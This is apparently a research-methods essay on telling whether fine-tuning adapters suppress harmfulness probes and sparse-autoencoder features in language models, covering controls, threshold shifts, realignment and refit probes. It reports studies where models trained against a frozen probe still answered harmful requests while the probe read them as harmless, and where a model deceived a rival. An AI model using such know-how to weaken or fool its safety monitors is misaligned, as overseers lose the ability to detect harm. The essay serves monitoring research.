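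The same thing could happen with a harmfulness probe. A safety-trained model ordinarily refuses harmful requests, and training on thousands of refusals might strengthen the signal. S − C would then exaggerate the suppression. The best protection is to train the control on exactly the same answers as the suppression adapter and leave out only the internal loss, so that any effect of the answers occurs in both arms.

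Even a carefully matched control can differ in important ways from the model it is compared with. In another experiment, Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a mixture of insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice, and trained controls on a benign mixture with the same number of subjects, tokens and steps. The bad mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by an average of 128.2 nats, and the benign mixture raised it by 115.2, or 90% as much. The models' behavior differed far more. A judge model rated 26.9% of answers as misaligned after the bad mixture and 1.0% after the benign one.

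The bad answers may not account for all of the remaining 13 nats. Only the code and the medical advice had exact benign counterparts. Nadaf found no comparable benign data on finance and sports and used technical questions instead, so part of the difference could come from the change of topic. Training on the bad mixture may also have progressed further. Nadaf planned to test this by measuring how well each run had learned its own task, but the measurement failed on every run.

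Using the same prompts and answers removes differences in subject matter between the two arms but can make their progress even less equal. If the answers come from the base model, as in Gupta and colleagues' controls, the control adapter has little to learn because the model already gives those answers, and its weights may hardly move. The suppression adapter sees the same text, but its additional internal loss keeps changing its weights. S − C will then contain all the side effects of that loss, including those that would occur whichever concept it targeted.

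### Suppressing a harmless concept

The remaining control also has an internal loss, but this loss weakens a concept unrelated to safety. Everything else stays the same, including the prompts and answers. If the harmfulness probe's score also drops with this control, some of its drop with the suppression adapter comes from suppressing any concept, not from suppressing safety signals in particular.

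Nadaf found an effect of this kind with a different intervention. Preventing training from changing the weights along eight directions associated with a misaligned persona lowered a misalignment score by 0.541. The same restriction on eight random directions lowered it by 0.149, more than a quarter as much. This ratio is rough because the larger effect is only borderline significant when the analysis counts whole prompts instead of individual test items. But the random restriction had a measurable effect, and anyone comparing the persona restriction only with unrestricted training would have attributed that part of the reduction to the persona directions.

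The harmless concept should be about as prominent in the model as harmfulness. In another experiment, Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from the activations throughout training, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But the random directions may carry much less of the model's activity, and Nadaf didn't run a control matched for this. A suppression control has the same weakness if the model barely represents its concept. A reasonable match would have a similar probe AUROC at the same layer and account for a similar share of the variation in activations.

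The concept must also be unrelated to harmfulness in the training prompts. For example, one of the labels Tsatsos used for comparison directions was whether a prompt begins with "How". If most harmful training prompts begin with "How do I" and most harmless ones don't, weakening one concept will weaken the other. The researcher can prevent this by choosing prompts in which the label is equally common among harmful and harmless requests.

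After training, the control adapter should lower its target probe's score about as much as the suppression adapter lowers the harmfulness probe's score. If the target probe's score has hardly changed, the internal loss had little effect and the control is no better than one trained on text alone.

### What the recommended pair shows

Suppose the harmfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on the base model, 0.91 after training on the same prompts with ordinary answers, 0.87 after training to suppress a harmless concept, and 0.80 after training to suppress harmfulness. The two controls divide the total drop of 0.15 into parts of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.07.

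| Step | Change in AUROC | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base to ordinary answers: effect of the text | −0.04 | −0.43 |
| Ordinary answers to harmless concept: effect of suppressing something | −0.04 | −0.30 |
| Harmless concept to harmfulness: effect of the chosen target | −0.07 | −0.40 |

With only the first control, the researcher would report a targeted effect of −0.11, but −0.04 of that would have occurred with any target. With only the second, the researcher could not tell whether the drop of 0.08 from the base model came from the text or the internal loss. A report should name the control behind its targeted effect, because −0.11 (against the first control) and −0.07 (against the second) are both correct but measure different things.

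A control trained on general instructions would add less. It would split the effect of the text into the effect of training on any text and the effect specific to this text, leaving the other two parts unchanged. It is worth adding third if the harmfulness probe falls much further than the off-target probes under the ordinary-answers control. That pattern suggests that the training text itself weakens the safety signal, and the general control would show by how much. It is also the easiest control to compare with published results, because one of Duan's three adapters was trained on general instructions.

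Benign data from the same domain is mainly useful when the suppression data isn't available, for example when an auditor receives only the finished adapter. The auditor can then guess the subject and format of the missing data and build a close benign substitute. Training a second control on general instruction data would show how sensitive the result is to that guess.

If the budget covers only one trained control, it should be the one trained on ordinary answers. A control that suppresses a harmless concept can fail because the concept is too weak or too closely related to harmfulness, and this failure is hard to notice without a second control. Off-target probes can partly replace the harmless-concept control because they reveal general damage from the internal loss without extra training.

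The exception is suppression training with no text loss. The ordinary-answers control then needs a loss that the suppression adapter was not trained with, so the comparison mixes the effect of the goal with the effect of a different training method. The harmless-concept adapter is then the closer match and should come first.

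## Telling a lost signal from a moved one

In the last example, suppression training lowered the harmfulness probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.80, and the two controls showed how much of the drop each part of the training caused. They didn't show what had happened to the signal. The adapter may have removed the distinction between harmful and harmless requests from the activations, or only moved it to where the old probe no longer finds it. To find out, the researcher takes five readings on the base model and on every adapter in both arms, always at the same layer and on the same test prompts:

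1. The frozen probe's AUROC.
2. The frozen probe's detection and false-alarm rates at its original threshold.
3. Its detection rate after the researcher resets the threshold on benign prompts, so that the false-alarm rate returns to its original value.
4. Its AUROC on realigned activations, meaning activations that a linear map has converted back to the base model's coordinates.
5. The AUROC of a refit probe, trained afresh on the adapted model's activations.

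Resetting the threshold requires only benign prompts, realignment requires unlabelled prompts run through both models, and refitting requires labelled examples. Each step can also correct for more kinds of change than the one before, so the first step that restores performance indicates which kind of change the adapter made.

The table gives the readings for four simple changes, using the invented scores from the first section (harmless prompts centred on 0 and harmful prompts on 2, with a standard deviation and threshold of 1). Translation lowers every score by 1. Rotation turns the signal by 60°, which halves the separation that the frozen probe measures. Shrinkage halves the distance between the classes in the activations themselves but leaves the spread within each class unchanged. Erasure removes all difference between the classes.

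| Change | Frozen AUROC | Caught / false alarms at old threshold | Caught after reset | Realigned AUROC | Refit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84% / 16% | 84% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Translation | 0.92 | 50% / 2% | 84% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rotation | 0.76 | 50% / 16% | 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Shrinkage | 0.76 | 50% / 16% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Erasure | 0.50 | 16% / 16% | 16% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

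Translation changes only the rates at the old threshold. Rotation and shrinkage give identical results until the researcher realigns the activations or refits the probe. Realignment can't repair shrinkage because stretching the gap between the classes also stretches the noise. Real adapters usually combine several of these changes, so their results will fall between those in the table's rows.

### Why AUROC misses a uniform shift

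When an adapter adds the same vector to every activation, every score s becomes s + c. For a random harmful prompt with score s₊ and a random harmless one with score s₋,

AUROC = P(s₊ + c > s₋ + c) = P(s₊ > s₋)

The constant cancels. At a fixed threshold T it does not:

false-alarm rate = P(s₋ + c ≥ T) = P(s₋ ≥ T − c)

detection rate = P(s₊ + c ≥ T) = P(s₊ ≥ T − c)

Adding c to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by c, so both rates rise if c is positive and fall if it is negative.

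In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) tested this on 1,200 artificial examples. A pure translation left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Weakening the signal relative to the noise, as in the shrinkage row, lowered AUROC by up to 0.13. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large translation, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to a weaker signal.

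### Shifted scores in released models

Shire and Kim found large shifts of this kind in publicly released model updates. They fitted harmfulness probes on one version of a model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the next version. Between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, the false-alarm rate on Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset, rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. The update had raised scores for both benign and harmful prompts, so the share of harmful prompts caught also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%.

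Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in another, though AUROC hardly changed in any of them. In that last case, an update from one Mistral chat model to the next, the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Nobody had tried to suppress anything, but a researcher who looked only at the detection rate could easily have reported suppression.

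Most of the increases occurred when a base model became a chat model. Shire and Kim gave those models prompts as raw text but used the chat format for most of the other updates, so the prompt format may partly explain the increases.

A shift alone doesn't fully explain the changes, because updates also alter how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim's two-moment model includes both effects. If benign scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before an update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model replaces each old score s with

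μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new values reach the old threshold. For example, suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. A shift of 1 raises the rate to 9%, and a 30% wider spread raises it to 4%. Both together raise it to 15%.

Shire and Kim tested the model on 63 combinations of update and layer. It reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of them, compared with 46 for a model that includes only the shift. In the 22 combinations where the rate had clearly moved, the full model did so in 17 and the shift-only model in 9. The means and standard deviations came from the same updated scores whose false-alarm rate the model reproduced, so it describes a change but can't forecast one. The close fit is still a reason to report the mean and standard deviation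 of the harmful and the harmless scores in every arm, since those four numbers show whether an adapter shifted the scores, spread them out or brought the classes closer together.

Generic drift can raise detection at a fixed threshold, offsetting some of the drop caused by suppression. In all nine of Shire and Kim's LoRA runs, detection at the old threshold rose, by 3 to 4 percentage points after training on general instructions and by 10 to 38 points after safety training. If a control adapter raises detection by 4 points and a suppression adapter lowers it by 20, the targeted effect is a 24-point drop.

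### Resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 benign prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases from the first part of the study, including the Mistral update. It didn't always restore detection. After the update, the probe on the Mistral chat model caught fewer harmful prompts even at the new threshold, a loss that AUROC barely reflected. Its detection rate fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on Aegis and from 71.3% to 62.6% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix.

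The benign prompts used to reset the threshold should come from the same population as those that set the original one, and none should be in the test set. The sample should also be large. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten score above the threshold, so chance can put the true false-alarm rate roughly a third above or below the target.

### Realigning the activations

A new threshold can't help if the probe now ranks prompts in the wrong order. Realignment can, and it needs no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through a base model and its updated version, then fitted a matrix A that converts the updated activations back into the original ones. The frozen probe h then computes

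h(Aφ(x))

where φ(x) is the updated model's activation for prompt x. Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts outside the test set.

Of 216 cells, 111 needed repair because AUROC had dropped by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. Realignment repaired all of them by Duan's criterion, which requires recovering half the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90. Typical results were much better, with harmfulness probes ending at 0.954 to 0.958 (0.951 on the base model) and privacy probes at 0.853 to 0.861 (0.855 on the base model). When Duan used random rotations or fitted the map on activations from mismatched prompts, the probes became much worse. The recovery therefore depends on fitting the map to activations from matching prompts.

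This agrees with Duan's refit probes, which regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 cells, so the signal in these models had mostly moved.

For a linear probe, the realigned score is w · Ax + b, which equals (Aᵀw) · x + b. The realigned probe is therefore another linear probe on the adapted model, and it can't recover a distinction that no linear probe could find. If its AUROC is clearly higher than the refit probe's, then refitting missed a better linear probe, because it had too little training data or poor settings.

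The map usually has to do more than rotate the activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) studied small models during continued training. Frozen probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps, and a linear map with a constant offset restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift, and full recovery required a distortion in roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

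Realignment restores rankings more reliably than error rates. Shire and Kim tried it on 27 updates and fine-tuned models. A map fitted by regularized regression left the false-alarm rate wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27, and a map limited to rotations and reflections did so in 13. A realigned probe therefore needs its own threshold before anyone reports its detection rate.

### A targeted drop that leaves the signal readable

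Refit probes usually do well after ordinary fine-tuning, but a good refit reading does not establish that the frozen probe's drop was generic. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) contains a case where that inference clearly fails. The study started with two models, from the Mistral and Llama families, that readily complied with harmful requests. To make them safer, it rewarded them for keeping their activations on the harmless side of a harmfulness probe's boundary, and included a KL penalty.

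When the probe stayed frozen during training, the models met the training goal but continued to answer harmful requests, with answers scoring above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers fell together until both were on the harmless side. Newly trained linear probes could still separate the harmful answers from the harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

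This drop was targeted, because the training goal was to lower that probe's scores. But the readings resemble the translation row in the table, as do the readings from many ordinary updates in Shire and Kim's study. A refit probe shows whether the distinction is still linearly readable, but only a control adapter can show whether benign training would have caused the same drop in the frozen probe's reading.

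Models became less harmful when the researchers kept updating the probe during training. The updated linear probe's direction turned by up to about 90°, yet fresh linear probes on the finished models still reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. These scores come from each model's best layer, which could hide a loss at another layer. The researchers also refitted probes at each layer, and most layers remained readable. The losses were larger on some test data. On one of four datasets, the AUROC for a Mistral model trained with a set of non-linear probes fell from 0.97 to 0.91.

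The researcher should calculate the targeted effect separately for each reading. Suppose the frozen readings are the same as in the earlier example, and new probes give the refit values below.

| Reading | Base | Control | Suppression | Targeted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen AUROC | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| Refit AUROC | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

Suppression training lowered the frozen probe's AUROC by 0.11 more than control training did. A refit probe still shows an extra loss of 0.04, so suppression has probably made the distinction harder to read at this layer. Refitting recovers the other 0.07, but that figure doesn't cleanly measure how much of the signal moved, because the refit probe may have found a different cue for harmfulness and losses in AUROC aren't simply additive.

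### When refit probes lose accuracy too

Ordinary training can also lower a refitted probe's score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The training rewarded good code and wasn't meant to hide anything from the probe. A frozen probe's score still fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the drop. The paper cautions that the gap between the two scores doesn't separate rotation from loss of information.

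Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found an even larger drop in a model trained without a probe. They used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to prefer less toxic replies. They chose the preferred replies with an ordinary text classifier for one model, a single probe for another, and a set of ten probes for a third. After training, the AUROC of refit probes was 0.770 with the classifier, 0.926 with one probe and 0.992 with ten.

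If Wehner and Fritz had treated the classifier-trained model as an ordinary control, they would have estimated negative suppression in the other two. However, each condition had only one training run, and the results were noisy. They also ran the probes on each model's own replies, which differed in wording and in how many were toxic. The classifier-trained model's replies were toxic 11% of the time, compared with 14% and 15% for the others, so its probes may have had fewer toxic examples to train on.

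Dingeto describes a clearer case of lost information. The experiment used stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the correct facts for every activation were known. Training pulled the model's activations towards reconstructions that contained only part of their content. Freshly trained probes then lost accuracy at every training strength Dingeto tried, because training had removed information missing from the reconstructions. The model still predicted text as well as before.

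That training wasn't aimed at any particular fact, so even the erasure of a concept doesn't prove that a model's makers targeted it. A suppression adapter with an internal loss could also erase information as a side effect. The best test is the control that suppresses a harmless concept. If harmfulness becomes equally hard to read in that control, the erasure has little to do with the choice of target.

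### Fitting the new probe fairly

A refit probe can classify every training prompt correctly even after the signal has been completely erased. In a space of d dimensions, a linear classifier can separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling, unless the points line up in special ways. XSTest has 450 prompts, and the activations Tsatsos used had at least 3,584 dimensions, so only the probe's score on held-out prompts is informative. Tsatsos held out whole kinds of prompts, which is a stronger test than a random split because close variants of a training prompt can't end up in the test set.

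Held-out prompts also need to resemble the situations in which people will use the probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers fitted truth probes on trials in which a model dealt with an ally, then tested them on trials with a rival, whom the model often deceived. Under one of several versions of the model's instructions, a refit probe and a frozen probe both classified the held-out ally trials perfectly. On the rival trials, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refit probe only 0.080.

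An AUROC of 0.080 means that the probe ranked about 92% of pairs backwards. The activations still separated true statements from false ones, but the refit probe had learned a cue whose relation to truth reversed when the model started lying. Across pairs of instructions that produced similar rates of deception, refit AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335, compared with 0.025 for the frozen probe. A difference between two refit AUROCs can therefore come from the probes as well as from the models. The paper adds that a frozen direction isn't automatically the better measure. A control study needs both frozen and refit probes, and should report AUROCs below 0.5 as they are instead of treating them as lost signals.

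Probes in every arm should use the same training prompts, number of examples, search over settings and stopping rule. The base model also needs a new probe trained the same way, because comparing a well-tuned original probe with hastily refitted ones would make the signal appear weaker even if it hadn't changed.

Research on detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings shows how large such errors can be. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) re-examines a study that had reported large benefits from adapting pretrained models. For one model, the published code attached the probe to the wrong layer and failed to turn off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Correcting both errors raised the unadapted model's AUROC from about 0.65 to 0.92, and the gain from adaptation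 fell from 0.087 to almost nothing.

In other comparisons, two apparent gains of about 0.21 shrank once every arm had the same search over 30 probe settings. LoRA adapters often use dropout, so researchers should check that it is off before saving activations from either arm.

### Control tasks

A strong probe may learn a task from its training examples even when the activations don't represent the concept in any usable form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this with arbitrary labels. In their control task for part-of-speech tagging, each distinct word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe has to memorize each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

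Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is a good reason to refit a linear probe first. If the linear probe fails, a more flexible one may still find the signal, but without a control task, its success does not count as evidence that the model kept the distinction.

To measure how well a harmfulness probe can memorize, the arbitrary labels must follow something that recurs in the test set, such as the topic of a request. If the labels are shuffled across all prompts, any probe will score about 0.5 on held-out prompts, however well it memorizes.

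*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this approach for probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper trains control probes with the same design and regularization on two other sets of labels. One set gives all states at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROCs were higher than those of the shuffled-label probes by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes detected more than position.

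A harmfulness study could use topic in place of position. Giving each topic one random label shows how well a probe can do by recognizing topics alone. Shuffling the real labels within each topic shows whether the probe distinguishes harmful from harmless requests on the same topic.

A probe can score high on a control task without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that was 74% accurate on randomly assigned word tags, only 20 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. Activations that identify each word contain enough information to recover any label attached to words, so the method may have been using information already in the activations.

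This objection matters less when every adapter is tested on the same control task. If the refit AUROC for harmfulness drops under suppression but the AUROC for arbitrary topic labels doesn't, the adapter has made harmfulness, but not topic, harder to read. If both drop, the activations probably carry less information about the prompts in general.

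## Reading feature activations after fine-tuning

A linear probe's score changes only when the model's activation moves along the probe's direction. The activation of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature can fall for other reasons, because the SAE was trained on the original model's activations and may represent the adapted model's poorly.

A feature may activate less after fine-tuning because the concept has weakened, which is the effect a suppression study is designed to detect. The activations may instead have moved in directions that the dictionary reconstructs poorly. In that case, the model may still represent the concept in a form that the feature doesn't detect.

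A change in the length of the activations can also switch a feature off. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2.0, no bias term and an input of 2.1 on a harmful request. If fine-tuning makes every activation 10% shorter, the input falls to 1.89 and the feature reads zero. A frozen probe would still rank all prompts in the same order, so its AUROC wouldn't change.

Finally, in a TopK dictionary, a feature may drop to zero because another feature's score has risen above its own. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes this design, which keeps the k features with the highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero.

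### A feature that disappears while its input stays the same

In this example, the dictionary has k = 3, and a control adapter trained on cooking recipes makes the model represent numbered lists more strongly. The table shows four features' scores on one token of a harmful request and their activations after the TopK step.

| Feature | Base score | Base activation | Adapted score | Adapted activation |
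|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Chemistry | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmful request | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Numbered list | 2.1 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The adapter added a vector at right angles to the direction that the harmful-request feature reads, so that feature's score is still 2.5. But the list feature now scores 2.8 and takes third place. A researcher who saves only the activations would report that the harmful-request feature has vanished, although a probe along the same direction would show no change.

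Saving the scores from before the TopK step reveals the problem. It also shows which features were at risk of dropping out. For example, the harmful-request feature was only 0.4 ahead of the strongest excluded one. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses a similar margin, a feature's score minus the cutoff, to study features that drop out when someone paraphrases a sentence.

Whether features compete depends on the dictionary. In the threshold design that McDougall and colleagues favour, each feature has its own cutoff. The design in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) makes features compete across a batch of tokens during training, but uses a fixed threshold afterwards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies a TopK dictionary from GPT-4o's base model to later versions of the model. Only 64 of that dictionary's 2.1 million features can be active on a token,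 so competition can affect the readings.

### Gemma Scope and LoRA adapters

Prasanth K tested how well a base model's dictionary describes what a LoRA adapter adds. The study used the rank-16 adapter from the first section and three others, of rank 4, 8 and 32, trained on the same Alpaca examples, with α always twice the rank. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, Google's public set for Gemma-2, and had 16,384 features per layer.

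For each token, Prasanth K subtracted the base model's activation from the adapted model's and ran the difference through the dictionary. The relative error is the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the difference, so a dictionary that always returned zero would score 1.

Prasanth K also trained new dictionaries on the differences and used principal angles to compare their 256 main directions with Gemma Scope's. These angles are 0° where the two sets share a direction and 90° where they are perpendicular.

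| Rank | Error, layer 5 | Error, layer 22 | Error, layer 38 | Mean angle, layer 5 | Mean angle, layer 22 | Mean angle, layer 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.46 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 74.3° | 72.4° | 74.6° |
| 8 | 2.26 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 74.0° | 72.8° | 74.7° |
| 16 | 2.38 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 73.0° | 72.4° | 74.2° |
| 32 | 2.15 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 73.0° | 73.0° | 74.4° |

At every rank and layer, Gemma Scope did worse than returning zero, and rank made little difference. Prasanth K concludes that audits that use base-model dictionaries may miss what an adapter contributes.

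The reconstruction errors are weak evidence for this, because Gemma Scope learned to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them. Its decoder adds the same constant vector to every output, and because the differences at layer 5 were short, that constant may account for much of the error there. An auditor would give Gemma Scope the whole adapted activations, which changed much less. Their similarity to the base model's activations never fell below 0.93, where 1 means the same geometry.

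The angles are also close to what chance would produce. Two random sets of 256 directions in Gemma's 3,584-dimensional space have a mean angle of about 77°. Prasanth K also matched each new feature to its closest Gemma Scope feature and found an average cosine of about 0.071. The study compares this with zero, the expected cosine for one random pair, but the best match among 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.067.

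The new features therefore have almost no relation to the old ones, but two dictionaries trained separately on the base model might not match well either. Prasanth K didn't run that comparison and lists it as a priority. The new dictionaries cut reconstruction error on unseen text by 46% to 86%, so the differences have some regular structure. However, each rank had only one training run, and the adapted models gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts.

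### When base dictionaries still work

Dictionaries trained on a base model usually reconstruct a fine-tuned model's whole activations well. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a chat model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. According to Tsatsos's summary, a dictionary from the base model preserved 98.85% of the performance on Mistral-7B, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%.

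The base dictionary failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually far from the base model's. In all the models, dictionaries also failed on activations of extreme length, which made up less than 1% of the total. Kissane and colleagues left these activations out of most of their tests.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the model's effect on reconstruction error from the text's effect. Across six pairs of base and chat models, the error rose by about 5% when the base model processed chats instead of web text, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat model processed the same chats. Comparing reconstruction error between arms is therefore fair only if all arms process the same text.

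Reconstruction can be good even when different features are active. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. On those tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks, three of them with 2,000 examples each. After training on sentence-pair reasoning, the cosine similarity between the original and new activations at layer 22 was 0.96, but the cosine similarity between the two lists of feature activations was 0.56. The feature similarity was 0.71 after training on either school mathematics or refusals.

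Fine-tuning affected some features unrelated to the task. Chopra shifted the original activations along the main directions of change and examined features that switched on or off. After the sentence-pair training, four of the ten features at layer 22 concerned programming. A drop in a harmfulness feature could be a similar side effect.

The studies disagree partly because they test dictionaries on different tasks. Gemma Scope reconstructs an adapter's difference vectors badly, but this is weak evidence about how well it reconstructs whole activations. Reconstructing whole activations well is also easier than keeping the same features active.

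How far the activations have moved also matters, as Gemma v1 suggests, and this distance varies with the prompts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that fine-tuning moved activations about three to five times as far on prompts from the training domain as on neutral ones. Reconstruction became much worse only in Llama-3.3-70B, the model with the largest shift on in-domain prompts. These autoencoders describe activations in words, so the result may not carry over to SAEs. Still, harmful requests are in-domain prompts for a suppression adapter, and an SAE that works on neutral text may fail on them.

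How well a dictionary fits a fine-tuned model can also depend on the layer. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models for five rounds on text the models had written themselves, and trained control models on real text for the same number of tokens and steps. On Gemma-2-2B, the original dictionary reconstructed the self-trained model's activations about as well as the control's at layer 5, but much worse at layer 19.

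Gupte and colleagues then continued training the dictionaries on the new activations, which removed most of the extra reconstruction error. On the smaller Pythia-160M, probes using only the best one to five features still did worse than in the control, but probes using all the features showed little or no loss. The information remained but was spread over more features. Gemma showed no such lasting effect. Each model had only one training run per arm.

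For example, rotating a dictionary's features within the space they span leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but may divide a concept that one feature used to represent among several. A low reconstruction error therefore means that the dictionary probably still fits the activations overall, but it doesn't establish that a particular feature has kept its old meaning.

### The features that fall furthest

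Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, gives a reason not to list the features that fell most under the suppression adapter and check whether they concern safety. The method looks for signs of harmful training data by passing the difference between a base and a fine-tuned model's activations through a dictionary trained on the base model. Parekh then examined how features changed when an intervention amplified that difference.

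The most suppressed features were active on most text and reflected formatting, punctuation and style. Their average activation fell from 2–3 to 0.5–1. Features that had been almost inactive, at 0.002–0.02, rose to 15–96 times their original level. The pattern was the same in three model families.

The amplification exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning, so the sizes of these changes don't apply directly to an ordinary adapter. But even without amplification, ranking features by the size of the drop will still tend to select dense ones, many of which describe style. A feature's average activation can't fall by more than its starting value, so a feature that starts at 2.5 can fall much further than one that starts at 0.01. Ranking by percentage tends to select rare features instead, because they can lose 100% of their activation through changes on a handful of tokens.

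### Massive activations

In many models, a few coordinates take very large values on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these massive activations can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along a single direction, which they call PC1 (first principal component).

A dictionary that reconstructs PC1 well gets a good overall score even if it does badly on everything else. If PC1 carries a share w₁ of the variance, then

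error outside PC1 ≈ total error / (1 − w₁)

where both errors are shares of the variance left unexplained. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside PC1. If an adapter doubled the second figure to 66%, the first would still be below 0.1%, and a table of total errors would show almost no difference between the arms.

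Massive activations also affect which features a TopK dictionary selects. In three of the models, features partly aligned with PC1 took about 63 of the 64 places on tokens with massive activations. If an adapter produced massive activations on a few more tokens, nearly all ordinary features would switch off on those tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same mechanism in a newly initialized dictionary, where a few features are selected almost every time and most others never become active.

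The problem is small in some public dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, the error outside PC1 is typically at most 1.05 times the total error. The ratio is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 for Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models. Removing activations with extreme norms lowers the Qwen Scope ratio to about 1.03. Leaving out only the first token isn't always enough. Doing so cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

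A control study can handle this by choosing a length cutoff in advance and excluding the same tokens from every arm. It should also report the reconstruction error outside the base model's PC1 and leave out features whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. Delisle and Tan's version of this last filter removed at most 4% of the active features.

### A procedure for feature readings

The researcher should choose the harmfulness features on the original model, with separate prompts, before training any adapter. Among thousands of features, the activations of some will fall sharply by chance, and the researcher could easily find a safety-related description for one of them afterwards.

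A fixed list of features can miss those that take on a new role during fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues selected 64 features that respond to harmful requests in base Gemma-2-2B and did the same for its chat version. Only five features were on both lists. A suppression study usually starts from a chat model that already refuses, so its lists should change less. Repeating the selection on the adapted models is still worthwhile, as long as the report labels the result exploratory.

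Every arm then needs a reconstruction error on the test prompts as well as the feature reading. It also helps to separate how often a feature is active from how strongly it responds, as in this invented example.

| | Base | Control | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens with the feature active | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Mean activation when active | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean activation over all tokens | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
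| Variance outside PC1 left unexplained | 20% | 21% | 22% |

The targeted effect on the mean activation is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. The feature is active on fewer tokens but just as strong when active, which suggests that a threshold or competition is involved. The researcher should check the scores from before the threshold or competition is applied. If the unexplained variance in the suppression arm were 40% instead of 22%, the drop might reflect a failing dictionary, and a refit probe would be better evidence about the concept.

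The next step is to compare the safety feature's drop in activation with the drops in control features. Control features represent unrelated concepts but had a similar firing rate and mean activation on the same prompts in the original model. Matching on both avoids comparing a rare harmfulness feature with a dense style feature. In a TopK dictionary, the control features should also have a similar margin above the cutoff.

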